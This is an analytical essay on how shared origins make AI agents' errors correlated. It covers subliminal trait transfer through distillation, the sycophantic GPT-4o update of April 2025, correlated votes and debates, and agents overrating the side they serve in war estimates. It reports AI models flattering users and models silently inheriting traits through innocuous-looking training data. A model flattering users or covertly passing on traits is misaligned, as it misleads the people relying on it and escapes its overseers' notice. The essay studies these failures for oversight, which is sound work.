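Developers often train a *student* model on the output of a *teacher* model, a process called *distillation*, because this is cheaper than paying people to write examples. The student learns to imitate the teacher's answers, so it can pick up any mistake in them, whatever base model it started from. If the teacher exaggerates threats in its sample intelligence reports, the student will probably learn to exaggerate them too.

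In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a trait can also pass between models through data that seem unrelated to it, which they called *subliminal learning*. They instructed a teacher model to love owls, for example, and then asked it to continue lists of random-looking numbers. They discarded any reply that contained anything except numbers, fine-tuned a student model on the rest without the instruction about owls, and asked the student to name its favourite animal. When the student started as a copy of the teacher's base model, it often named the teacher's animal.

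*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Cloud and colleagues found subliminal learning reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and less consistently in models with public weights. Transfer largely failed when the teacher and student had different base models.

Cloud and colleagues proposed a mathematical reason, which Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, summarise. A simplified version goes as follows. Suppose teacher and student start with the same weights, and the teacher then acquires its trait through a small change Δ in those weights. Its outputs on the number lists change by approximately JΔ, where the matrix J records how much each output responds to each weight. A small training step that brings the student's outputs closer to the teacher's changes the student's weights by ηJᵀJΔ, where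 η is a positive step size. The overlap between the student's change and the teacher's is

Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0.

The overlap can't be negative, so in this approximation the student never moves away from the teacher. Normally the student moves somewhat towards the teacher, even though the training data contain only numbers. If Δ also makes the teacher favour owls, the student may come to favour them too. The argument fails when the teacher and student have different base models, because a given weight has a different function in each, so copying the teacher's outputs need not move the student in the direction of Δ.

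Several later experiments also suggest that the base model matters. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, tried to transfer a preference for cats, dogs or tigers between an OLMo model and a Qwen model, in both directions, and concluded that no transfer occurred. *Beyond Owls* (2026) tested a skill instead, using a Qwen teacher that could count the letters in words with 97.6% accuracy. A student copy of the same Qwen model got better at counting letters after training on the teacher's answers to unrelated requests, though it stayed far below the teacher. A Nemotron student trained on the teacher's answers scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for a control student that had learned from an ordinary teacher.

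Tang and colleagues found that the boundary is less sharp. They used small public models called Pythia and could vary the starting weights and the order of the training text separately. They compared each student with controls that had learned from an unbiased teacher's numbers.

| What teacher and student had in common | Students that beat every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
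| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights only | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Order of training text only | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

The gain is the rise, in percentage points, in the probability that the student names the teacher's animal. It was positive in every condition, but much larger when the teacher and student were copies of the same model. All the Pythia models in the table were trained on the same text, so Tang and colleagues repeated the test with OLMo models, some of which were trained on different text. The median gain was 9.6 points for copies of the same model and 2.5 points for models that differed in both starting weights and training text.

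Sharing a base model gave no consistent advantage in another form of distillation, in which the student writes the text and the teacher supplies its probabilities for every possible next word. The preference passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings. A likely reason is that the teacher's probabilities include those for animal names, even where no animal appears in the text. In one test between two sizes of Pythia, almost no transfer remained after the researchers removed those names from the training signal. Developers increasingly use this form of distillation, so a different base model may offer less protection in practice than it did in the number experiments.

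Subliminal learning is also fragile. Nief and colleagues trained a student model to like wolves under a standing instruction that called it ChatGPT. When tested with the same instruction, the student named wolves in up to 97.9% of its answers. With no instruction, it named them in 13.0%, not far above the 8.9% for a model without this training. Two agents could therefore inherit the same trait but show little sign of it until their instructions matched the one used in training.

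Nief and colleagues went further and called the effect an artefact of *low-rank adaptation*, a low-compute method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on. Feng and colleagues disagree. On one set of 25,800 number lists from a teacher model that favoured cats, a student model with the smallest add-on named cats 87% of the time, while a student whose weights could all change did so 3% of the time. With much more data, the second kind of student also acquired the preference. Tang and colleagues also obtained transfer without low-rank adaptation.

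These experiments show that models with a common base model can pass traits to one another through data that looks harmless. The experiments mostly involve favourite animals, and the Pythia models are tiny by current standards. The claim that a tendency to overrate threats would spread in the same way is an inference, and nobody knows how many of the errors shared by commercial models arose this way.

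### Competition on the same leaderboards

Developers also watch the same public rankings. On LM Arena, people compare two models' answers without knowing which model wrote each, and their votes determine the models' ratings. If every developer tries to please the same voters, the models might become similar even if the developers share no data or weights.

Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, analyse this as a game. Each developer divides its investment among skills such as coding and mathematics. If θᵢₖ is developer i's level in skill k, and wₖ is the weight of that skill in the ranking, the developer's payoff is

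uᵢ = average over rivals j of Σₖ wₖ σ(θᵢₖ − θⱼₖ) − cost of investment.

The function σ turns a lead in skill into a chance of winning a comparison. If all developers turn investment into skill in the same way, which is the crucial assumption, the game has an equilibrium in which they invest identically and end up with identical models. In an equilibrium, no developer can gain by changing its own plan alone. If the equilibrium is stable, small differences between developers lead to small differences between models.

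Larger differences between developers can lead them to specialise. In one example from Raman and colleagues, two skills have equal weight, and each developer gets four times as much from investing in its own strong skill as its rival would. Each then invests only in its strong skill. But different strengths do not guarantee different models. In their second example, two developers with very different methods invest in different things and still end up with almost the same balance of skills.

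They then examined LM Arena ratings from March 2024 to September 2026. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the gap between the leading model and the tenth-ranked model shrank by 53%, and the gap to the fiftieth shrank by 66%. Developers also improved most where they trailed, with a deficit 10 points larger associated with 4.8 points more improvement at the next release. Yet after adjusting for overall strength, the developers' profiles of strengths and weaknesses were about as similar as they would be if the scores were randomly reshuffled. The profiles still formed clusters. Google's and Meta's models were in one that was relatively strong in creative writing and weak in coding and mathematics, while OpenAI's and Anthropic's were in another.

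Raman and colleagues do not claim that the leaderboard caused these patterns, because competition and technology developed together. Their data also describe how good models are at broad kinds of task, not which cases they get wrong, so two models with equal ratings in every category could fail on entirely different questions. Still, Kim and colleagues found that errors overlap more among accurate models, so competition that brings many developers close to the top could increase overlap even if each keeps its own strengths. No one has tested this whole chain of reasoning.

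### From a shared weakness to a simultaneous failure

A weakness that two agents share can go unnoticed for years if nothing exposes it in both at once. Suppose one kind of satellite image fools both border monitors, and each agent receives such an image on 1 day in 100. If the images arrive independently, both agents will raise a false alarm on the same day about once in 27 years. If both receive the same images from one supplier, it will happen three or four times a year. Each agent is wrong on 1 day in 100 in either case, so neither government could tell the two cases apart from its own agent's record.

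A *common shock* is an event that reaches many agents together, such as an input they all receive, a source they all consult, or an update that changes them all.

Zinner (2026), in *When Models Fail to Repair the Same Mistake*, tested the effect of a common input. This September study, also from Future Shock, follows up the August working paper on difficulty-adjusted overlap. Zinner gave eight AI systems tasks containing a planted error, in areas such as arithmetic and extracting information from records. In one condition all eight received the same version of the error, and in the other each received one drawn at random from the same pool. The systems had to flag the error, locate it, correct it in a prescribed format and finish the task.

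| Outcome across 1,677 groups of tasks | Errors drawn separately | Same error for all |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of systems that failed to repair the error | 59.23% | 59.91% |
| At least four of the eight failed | 69.65% | 68.99% |
| All eight failed | 4.59% | 6.98% |

The average rose by 0.68 percentage points, which could easily be chance (uncertainty range −0.12 to 1.45). The number of cases in which all eight systems failed rose from 77 to 117. Average performance alone would not have revealed this increase, nor would a count of the cases in which at least half the systems failed.

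Even when the systems received separately drawn errors, they all failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Eight independent systems that each fail 59.23% of the time would all fail in about 1.5% of cases, and the observed rate was three times that. Some tasks were presumably hard for every system. Each system was also a model accessed through a particular provider, and Zinner warns against counting the eight as separate model families.

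The study missed its own criteria for success. The main analysis weighted the tasks differently from the plan, and Zinner skipped a check, due before data collection, that the study would have failed. The comparisons in the table were not part of the planned confirmatory test either. In the main analysis, a measure of how far failures cluster on the same tasks rose by about 13% for repairs. For noticing the error and for the final answer, the increases were small enough to be chance. The repair format was so strict that a system could solve a task and still be counted as failing to repair it. The result is therefore a plausible demonstration on artificial tasks, and it needs repeating. Because the same eight systems were used in both conditions, it also cannot show whether closely related models suffer more from a common shock than unrelated ones.

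Agents can also end up with the same input by looking things up. If both border monitors search the web after noticing unusual rail traffic, they may find the same false report of a mobilisation. Each would then treat the report as confirmation of what it had observed, and neither government would know that the other's agent had relied on it.

A possible case from everyday use occurred in October 2026, after the disclosure of a security flaw in PHP, a programming language behind many websites. Thousands of people published programs that supposedly proved an attacker could easily exploit it. Ten hours after the disclosure, Taylor (2026) wrote in *There isn't an easy exploit for this PHP vulnerability* that the programs did not work against an ordinary installation. Many succeeded only because the test system contained a separate, serious weakness, so they proved nothing about the PHP flaw.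 Taylor thought it unlikely that so many people had independently made such a strange mistake, and concluded that their AI assistants had made it for them.

That is a reasonable guess, but Taylor did not establish which assistants the programmers had used or count the defective programs. Some programmers may have copied one another. Early reports supported Taylor's wider claim that the flaw was hard to exploit. Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*, reported the next day that German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of no successful attempt. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* later reported that attackers had succeeded. Whether the flaw was hard to exploit does not affect the point about the defective tests. If Taylor is right about the tests' origin, one news event set thousands of people to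 work on the same problem with similar assistants, and many received the same bad judgment within hours.

Unlike a misleading input, an update can create a weakness and spread it at the same time. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The model became *sycophantic*, flattering users and endorsing their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

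In two accounts published over the following days, OpenAI traced the problem to a combination of training changes. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believed this had weakened the main reward signal, which had until then limited sycophancy. The new version had done well on OpenAI's standard tests, and users in a small trial had liked it. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy among its release checks and released the new version.

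This is the best documented of the common shocks described here, because the company that caused it also explained it. It involved a chatbot and its users, but agents on opposing sides could be exposed in the same way. If both border monitors ran on a model hosted and updated by its developer, one change could make both interpret the other side's exercises as more threatening, starting the same morning. Comparing the two agents would not reveal the shift, because both would have changed. Either government could still detect it by rerunning its agent on last year's images and checking whether the estimates had changed.

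## Why agreement between similar agents proves less than it seems

When a second agent confirms a warning, people usually trust the warning more. How much more they should trust it depends on how often the second agent would agree even if the first were wrong. A closely related agent may often do so. The official who reads their reports cannot tell a shared mistake from a correct reading, because the agents agree in both cases. *Scaling Sameness*, an article from Gradient Institute, describes such failures as looking like "successful corroboration".

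### How many independent judgments a group is worth

Survey statisticians have long had a similar problem. Ten answers from one household tell a pollster less than ten answers from ten households, because people who live together often think alike. A formula that the statistician Leslie Kish published in 1965 converts a group of correlated judgments into an equivalent number of independent ones. If there are n agents with the same error rate, and the errors of every pair correlate at r, the effective number is

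n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

The formula comes from the variance of an average. If each agent errs with probability p, the share of agents that err on a case has a variance of p(1 − p)/n when the errors are independent. When the errors have correlation r, the variance is (1 + (n − 1)r) times as large. The effective number is the number of independent agents that would give the same variance.

Five agents with an error correlation of r = 0.6 are equivalent to 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.6), or about 1.5, independent agents. Using more agents, even a hundred, would barely help, because the effective number can never exceed 1/r, which is about 1.67 here.

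*The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) gives an approximation for how often a majority vote is right when each agent is right with probability q:

Φ((q − ½) / √(q(1 − q)/n_eff)).

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If each agent is right 80% of the time, a vote among five independent agents is right about 95% of the time. With an error correlation of 0.6, the vote is right about 82% of the time, hardly better than one agent. The approximation is rough for so few votes, but its error is far smaller than this drop in accuracy.

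The correlation in the formula must be between errors. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) had five models classify software packages, found a correlation of about 0.52 and concluded that the five were equivalent to roughly 1.6 independent evaluations. But it calculated that correlation from all the models' answers, including the correct ones, so some of the apparent redundancy may come from models agreeing because they were right.

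### Separate and common failures

The effective number does not show how often all the agents will fail at once. Since the 1970s, engineers who assess nuclear plants have estimated this with the *beta-factor model*, which splits a component's failures into separate ones and ones with a common cause. Suppose a plant has two backup pumps, and each fails with probability Q when the plant needs it. A fraction β of those failures comes from causes that disable both pumps, such as a flood or a faulty maintenance procedure. The rest strike each pump separately. Then

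P(both fail) = βQ + ((1 − β)Q)².

If each of two pumps fails once in 100 times and a tenth of those failures come from a shared cause (β = 0.1), both fail about 1.1 times in 1,000. Independent pumps would both fail once in 10,000. A third pump would reduce only the chance of separate failures coinciding, so all three would still fail together about once in 1,000.

For rare failures, β nearly equals the correlation r, but it directs attention to causes, which an engineer can look for. The model crudely assumes that a common cause always disables every component, whereas a misleading satellite image might fool only three of five agents. Engineers estimate β from years of failure records, but hardly any comparable records exist for AI agents.

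### What a second alarm adds

Suppose a government has two agents watching the border, and an attack really is coming in 1% of the cases they assess. Each agent detects 95% of attacks and raises a false alarm in 5% of quiet cases. By Bayes' rule, the chance of an attack after one alarm is

(0.01 × 0.95) / (0.01 × 0.95 + 0.99 × 0.05) = 16%.

If the agents err independently, a second alarm raises this to

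(0.01 × 0.95²) / (0.01 × 0.95² + 0.99 × 0.05²) = 78%.

If the agents always err together, the second alarm adds no information and the chance of an attack stays at 16%. In an intermediate case, half of each agent's false alarms have a common cause while detections stay independent. The beta-factor formula then gives the share of quiet cases in which both agents raise a false alarm as 0.025 + 0.025², or about 2.6%. Two alarms therefore make an attack about 26% likely.

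| Errors of the two agents | Attacks with two alarms, per 1,000 cases | Quiet cases with two alarms, per 1,000 cases | Chance of attack after two alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 9.0 | 2.5 | 78% |
| Half of false alarms have a common cause | 9.0 | 25.4 | 26% |
| Always the same | 9.5 | 49.5 | 16% |

A third agent would not solve the problem. If half of the false alarms still came from a cause that affects all three agents, the probability of an attack after three alarms would remain at about 26%, compared with 99% if the alarms were independent.

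Now suppose the government will mobilise its reserves if it thinks an attack is more likely than not. After one alarm it waits, because the chance of an attack is only 16%. After two it mobilises, because its planners assumed the agents were independent and put the chance at 78%. If half of the false alarms in fact have a common cause, the true chance is 26%, and a government that knew this would wait for better evidence. This government will instead mobilise against about 25 peaceful exercises in every 1,000 cases, when its planners expected two or three.

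A rule that requires confirmation before any drastic step is meant to prevent rash decisions, but when the confirming agents are similar, it can make officials confident enough to make one. Officials who believe that two sources have confirmed an attack may also skip slower checks, such as telephoning the other government. Once the reserves move, the neighbouring state has reason to worry, because these preparations are real.

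Agreement that nothing is wrong can mislead in the same way. If each of the two agents misses 1 attack in 20, the share of attacks missed by both is 1 in 400 when their misses are independent, but 1 in 20 when they always miss the same attacks.

### What a vote can correct

Repeating a question does remove some errors. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model that usually multiplies correctly may get a problem wrong on one run and right on the next. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, had five copies of a small Qwen model answer questions independently and then took the most common answer. Compared with a single copy, voting raised accuracy from 81% to 99% in arithmetic and from 72.1% to 76.9% on average across seven tests.

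On questions about professional medicine, though, the vote improved accuracy only from 78.7% to 79.4%. A likely reason is that the model's arithmetic mistakes were mostly slips, while its medical mistakes came from gaps in knowledge that every copy had.

A vote among copies of a model amplifies the model's most common answer, whether right or wrong. If a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly 60% of the time, a vote among five copies is right 68% of the time, and a vote among 101 copies about 98%. If the model is right 40% of the time, the same votes are right 32% and 2% of the time. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) found that voting hurt small models' results on most problems in a hard science test.

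Some models hardly vary between runs. In *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026), models voted on behalf of individual citizens. Claude gave the same vote in all five runs for more than 99% of the citizens, and using five runs instead of one made no clear difference to the errors for the worst-represented group.

Letting a model reason before it answers can make its remaining errors more alike. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, collected 74,944 answers from otherwise identical models with reasoning switched on and off. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match when reasoning was on. Reasoning models may make fewer mistakes, but agreement between their runs is a weaker sign that the answer is right.

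Models from different developers can still make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The test had 1,000 sentence pairs, each labelled by 100 people, and the majority label counted as correct. The models' errors correlated at 0.39 on average, which made the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine agreed on 319 pairs and were wrong on 9.1% of those, compared with about 0.02% if they had been independent. The models' majority vote was right on 72.0% of all pairs, and the best single model on 71.8%.

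If the false alarms in the border example had a correlation of 0.39, the probability of an attack after two alarms would be about 30%. This figure is only illustrative, because classifying sentences is very different from judging troop movements.

Kohli's study also measures difficulty independently of the models, by how much the human labellers disagreed. This measure accounted for only 6.8% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved, or 13.5% with finer categories. This suggests that the models share more than a tendency to fail on hard cases, although models may not find the same cases hard as people do. The answer key is also unreliable for sentences that people dispute, and Kohli deliberately included many of them. But even on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models were worth only about 2.7 independent judges.

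A vote can also do worse than its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best model alone was right on 90.5%. The paper attributes this to shared errors, because models that failed on a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. But on 98.4% of questions at least one model was right, so the gap must also be partly due to weaker models outvoting stronger ones. Someone who does not know in advance which model is best might still sensibly prefer the vote.

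### When one agent reviews another

Goel and colleagues tested whether models are more lenient when they judge the work of models similar to themselves. They had 39 models answer 8,707 difficult exam questions twice, once as multiple choice and once in free text. Nine models then judged whether the free-text answers were correct, without seeing the right answer. The researchers used the multiple-choice answers to measure each model's true accuracy and, with CAPA, its similarity to each judge.

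The judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between marks and similarity. Accuracy explains part of this, because the more similar models also tended to be more accurate. Adjusting for accuracy reduced the correlation to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, the largest Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Qwen model had been right 41% of the time on the multiple-choice version and the Llama model 51%.

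Shared mistakes can explain why a judge model favors models similar to itself. Without an answer key, the judge has to rely on the answer it would give, so it will approve a mistake it would also make. Kim and colleagues give the same explanation for why judges overrate less accurate models. Goel and colleagues compare the effect to human interviewers who prefer candidates like themselves, though it doesn't require such a preference. They caution that they found a correlation and could not make a model less similar to a judge while leaving its abilities unchanged.

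The same study also tested whether similarity matters when one model trains another. Across 12 pairs of models and 15 language tasks, a small model learned a task and then labelled examples to train a larger one. The larger model's accuracy rose by 7.4 percentage points on average, and it usually gained more when the two models differed more. After adjusting for the difference in accuracy between the models, the correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.35. A similar teacher, like a similar reviewer, can correct fewer of the other model's mistakes.

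### When the agents discuss the case

Agents that discuss a question can still reach a false consensus, even though discussion, unlike voting, lets an agent with a good argument persuade the others. *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (Zhu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) examined six systems in which AI agents act as a team of doctors, with all agents in a team running on the same model. The researchers identified ten kinds of failure in 3,600 records of these discussions, then had another model look for them in 14,400 cases.

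In 98% of the cases, at least one agent repeated its initial view without going back to the evidence. In 5.1%, the team settled on the majority's wrong answer although a minority had been right. In one case, a radiology agent noticed enlarged ventricles in a brain scan, but the team followed two agents who thought the ventricles were normal. In another, an agent chose the right answer but misread a label in a photograph as a surgical clamp. The other agents adopted the false description, and the team unanimously chose a wrong answer.

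Decisions in the first round overruled a correct minority about 4% of the time, compared with 17–19% in later rounds. Discussion may not have caused the increase, because several of the systems stop once the agents agree, so their later rounds contain only disputed cases. The auditing model also produced some false positives, as medical experts rejected 48 of the 200 flagged failures they checked. *Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI* (Seck, 2026) cites a higher rate of overruled minorities, 24–38%, apparently from an earlier version of the study. The lower rates given here come from the revised version, which audited four times as many cases.

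*Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) compared discussion with the same amount of solitary thinking, which Zhu and colleagues did not do. The researchers gave three copies of a model the same question and let them answer over several rounds. In one condition the copies read each other's answers, and in the other each copy reread only its own. They ran the experiment with three small models on questions about knowledge, moral judgment and safety.

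| | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after three rounds of debate, compared with a vote before it | +1.2 points | +0.5 points (may be chance) | +1.2 points |
| Unanimous wrong answers after debate, compared with solitary reflection | +3.1 points | +7.4 points | +3.6 points |

Debate therefore made the final answer slightly more accurate at best, while making unanimous mistakes more common. In a longer, 12-round version, Batra and colleagues looked at questions on which the copies had initially disagreed. Three debating copies ended up equivalent to 1.02 to 1.07 independent judges, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 for copies that reflected alone. The debating copies' final agreement is therefore almost no more informative than one copy's answer. A low number is not bad in itself, since copies that all converge on the right answer also stop being independent.

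The copies' written reasons are also a poor guide to how they reached agreement. When a copy changed its answer after debate, the researchers could obtain the new answer before the copy had written any reasoning of its own in 49–65% of cases, compared with 13–35% after solitary reflection. An official who reads the transcript may see three separate arguments for a conclusion that two of the copies simply adopted.

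Choi and colleagues offer a mathematical reason why debate adds so little. In their model, each agent keeps a tally of support for each answer. Suppose every agent's tally is 6 for the right answer and 4 for a wrong one, so each gives the right answer 60% of the time. An agent then sees five answers and adds them to its tally. On average, 3 are right and 2 are wrong, which makes the new tally 9 to 6, still 60%. An individual agent may become more or less accurate by chance, but the expected accuracy never changes.

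The proof assumes that agents count answers without weighing the arguments for them. Debate can improve accuracy if good arguments persuade agents more often than bad ones do. Choi and colleagues raised accuracy by changing the debate so that correct answers had more influence. In their ordinary debates with the Qwen model, however, the best version averaged 73.8% accuracy, compared with 76.9% for a simple vote.

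### Different roles and different evidence

Developers often try to make copies more independent by giving them different roles. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (Ji, 2026) tested a sceptic, an advocate and a subject expert, all running on GPT-5.5, on whether a text supported a claim. Across six sets of claims, the advocate's and expert's errors correlated at 0.67 to 0.93. The sceptic differed more, and on one set its errors correlated with the advocate's at only 0.29. By Kish's formula, these correlations mean the three agents were equivalent to between 1.1 and 1.4 independent judges, depending on the claims.

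Rewriting the instructions helped little. In a separate test of 120 claims, the team failed on 49 with the original instructions and with all seven alternatives. Ji compared the team's accuracy with that of a single agent on a different model, so the study doesn't show whether three agents were better than one. It does illustrate that no such team can produce a crucial document through discussion if none of its agents has received it.

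Giving the copies different evidence can reduce the errors they share, which giving them different roles does not. Suppose one border monitor sees only satellite images and a copy of it sees only radio intercepts. The field hospitals may mislead the first but not the second, which never sees them. If separate evidence cut the share of false alarms with a common cause from half to a tenth, the probability of an attack given two alarms would rise from 26% to about 56%. The copies would still share their priors, so an exaggerated expectation of attack could mislead both, whatever evidence they saw.

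This benefit depends on the agents telling each other what they know. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) describes a test of this from social psychology. Each agent receives some facts that all the agents share and some that no other agent has. No agent can find the best option from its own facts, but a single agent with all the facts can. *Consilience* (2026) reports an experiment of this kind, with 65 tasks and 15 models, in which groups often agreed on a wrong answer even though they had all the necessary facts between them. Larger or generally stronger models did not reliably do better.

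Human groups have the same weakness. They spend more time on facts everyone already knows than on facts only some members know. So a ministry that buys radio intercepts for its second agent may gain little if the two agents mostly discuss the satellite images they both already have.

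## When both sides of a dispute hold the same mistaken belief

A mistake shared by two advisers to the same government only does harm. When opposing governments share a mistake, it can do some good by leading them to agree about who would win a war, since disagreement about this is a common explanation of war. Whether a shared mistake calms a dispute depends on what the mistake is about and whether it favours the same side in both agents' estimates.

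### Why opponents usually have a deal to find

War destroys things that both sides value, so some settlement should nearly always leave both better off than fighting. The political scientist James Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, used a simple model of this to ask why wars happen anyway. States A and B dispute a territory with a total value of 1. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability p and B wins all of it otherwise. The war costs them c_A and c_B, measured as shares of the territory's value. War is therefore worth p − c_A to A on average, and 1 − p − c_B to B. If A instead receives a share x peacefully and B keeps the rest, both do better than by fighting whenever

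p − c_A < x < p + c_B.

With even odds and costs of 0.1 each, both sides would rather accept any division that gives A between 40% and 60% of the territory than fight. The width of this range is the sum of the two costs. The model assumes that the states can divide the territory, or that one can pay the other for it, and that neither government likes gambling.

Governments have to act on estimates of p, and their estimates can differ. Let p_A be A's estimate of its own chance of winning, and p_B be B's estimate of A's chance. A will accept no less than p_A − c_A, and B will concede no more than p_B + c_B. No division satisfies both if

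p_A − p_B > c_A + c_B.

Fearon's example is the Russo-Japanese War, which began in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff gave his own side an even chance. In the model, estimates that far apart leave room for a deal only if the two sides' costs of fighting add up to nearly half the value of what they are fighting over.

### The same error or opposite errors

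Suppose the true odds are even, each government would lose the equivalent of 10% of the territory by fighting, and both governments' agents put A's chance of winning at 65%. The deals that both governments would accept shift from those giving A 40–60% of the territory to those giving it 55–75%. The governments can still avoid a war, but if they settle in the middle of the new range, B keeps 35% of the territory, less than the 40% that fighting would have been worth to it.

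Correcting the error on only one side can make a deal harder to reach. If B switches to an accurate agent, B will concede at most 60% while A still insists on at least 55%, so the range of possible deals shrinks from 20 points to 5. If both agents had started from an estimate of 0.75, A would insist on at least 65%, and no deal would be possible after B switched.

Now suppose each agent overrates the side it serves by 0.15. A's agent puts A's chance at 0.65, and B's agent puts it at 0.35. A demands at least 55% and B offers at most 45%, so they cannot settle. This can happen even if the agents are exact copies of one model, because both are disposed to favour their employer and they have different employers. A test of general knowledge would not reveal this bias, since it gives the agents no side to favour, and their errors on it could match perfectly.

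Real errors would also vary from one dispute to the next. If each agent's estimate of A's chance has an error with standard deviation s, and the two errors have correlation r, then the variance of the difference between the estimates is

Var(p_A − p_B) = 2s²(1 − r).

If s = 0.15 and the errors are normally distributed, p_A exceeds p_B by more than 0.2, the sum of the costs, in about 17% of disputes when the errors are independent, about 2% when their correlation is 0.8, and about 24% when it is −0.8. A negative correlation would arise if the agents tended to overrate their own sides in the same disputes.

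These figures assume that neither agent favours its own side on average. The table adds such a tilt.

| Average overrating of own side | No deal, r = −0.8 | No deal, r = 0 | No deal, r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 17% | 2% |
| 0.05 | 36% | 32% | 15% |
| 0.10 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.15 | 64% | 68% | 85% |

Agents whose other errors are alike make a deal more likely if they tilt only slightly toward their own sides, but less likely once the tilt exceeds 0.10. Above that level, the average gap between their estimates is too wide for a deal, and only random disagreement, which similar agents have less of, occasionally narrows it enough. Predicting whether similar agents would calm a dispute therefore requires knowing how far they favour their own sides.

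### Do language models favour the side they serve?

The most direct evidence comes from debates. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) had ten models argue against copies of themselves on six policy motions. The researchers told each copy that its opponent was equally capable. After each of three speeches, the copies privately stated their chance of winning. The average rose from 64.1% after the opening speech, which they wrote before seeing the other side's arguments, to 75.2% after the last. In 35% of the debates, both copies ended up more than 75% confident of winning.

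If two governments' agents judged a war this way, their estimates would be 28 percentage points apart at the start and 50 points apart at the end. But a debater that has just written a one-sided speech may be more partisan than an analyst who has to produce an estimate. The models were also older, and their starting estimates differed, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 56% and Gemini 2.0 Flash at 43%, below even odds.

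People are also overconfident. Prasad and Nguyen cite a study of college debaters whose average confidence was 65%, so replacing human advisers with agents would not necessarily increase overconfidence. But the human estimates varied much more, so one side's modesty will sometimes offset the other's confidence. This happens less often between copies of a reliably overconfident model.

When the instructions stated that the chance of winning was exactly 50%, average confidence started at 50.0% and rose only to 57.1%, and no debate ended with both copies above 75%. A government can't easily include the correct probability in its instructions, because it consults the agent when nobody knows that probability.

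Models also lean towards the person they are helping. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026) compared the judgments of GPT-4.1 and a small Qwen model with and without information about the user's position. The information shifted the judgments, mostly in the user's favour, and instructing the models to ignore it did not solve this. Showing a model the answer of a fresh copy that had never received the information helped much more, though the models sometimes overrode that answer. A ministry could likewise ask a fresh copy about "State A" and "State B" without revealing which one it works for. This would be hard with real intelligence, since a file of intercepted enemy messages reveals which side collected it.

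Other experiments found less bias. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026) repeated four experiments on political opinions with ten models. Models without an assigned personality did not seem to copy the human pattern of *motivated reasoning*, the habit of weighing evidence so as to reach a conclusion one already wants. In *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (2025), models that divided resources while playing one of the recipients sometimes favoured themselves and sometimes gave up part of their own share. An assigned role evidently does not always produce bias, but none of these experiments tested estimates of military strength.

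Bias can also enter before an agent estimates anything. *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law* (2025) warns that a model acting as one party's lawyer may be selective about which facts it includes in a summary. A minister who reads only that summary could then reason soundly and still reach a biased conclusion.

Even the language of a question can change a model's answer. Kazenwadel and Steinert (2023), in *How User Language Affects Conflict Fatality Estimates in ChatGPT*, asked GPT-3.5 how many people had died in particular airstrikes in the Israeli-Palestinian and Turkish-Kurdish conflicts. Its estimates were about 27% lower, give or take 11 points, in the attacker's language than in the language of the group under attack. GPT-3.5 is long out of date, but the example shows how one model can give two governments conflicting accounts of the same event without being told which government is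 using it.

### Why a common prior does not guarantee agreement

Agents built on one foundation model may well start from similar priors, and a theorem by the mathematician Robert Aumann seems to imply that such agents will end up agreeing. In *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), Aumann proved that if two people have the same prior, and their current estimates of an event's probability are *common knowledge*, those estimates must be equal, even if the two have seen different evidence. Common knowledge means that both know the estimates, each knows that the other knows them, and so on without end.

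Aumann illustrates this with a coin of unknown bias. Two people start by thinking every possible bias is equally likely, and each privately tosses the coin once. One gets heads and puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3, while the other gets tails and puts it at 1/3. When they tell each other these numbers, each can work out the other's result. Both now know of one head and one tail, so both move to 1/2.

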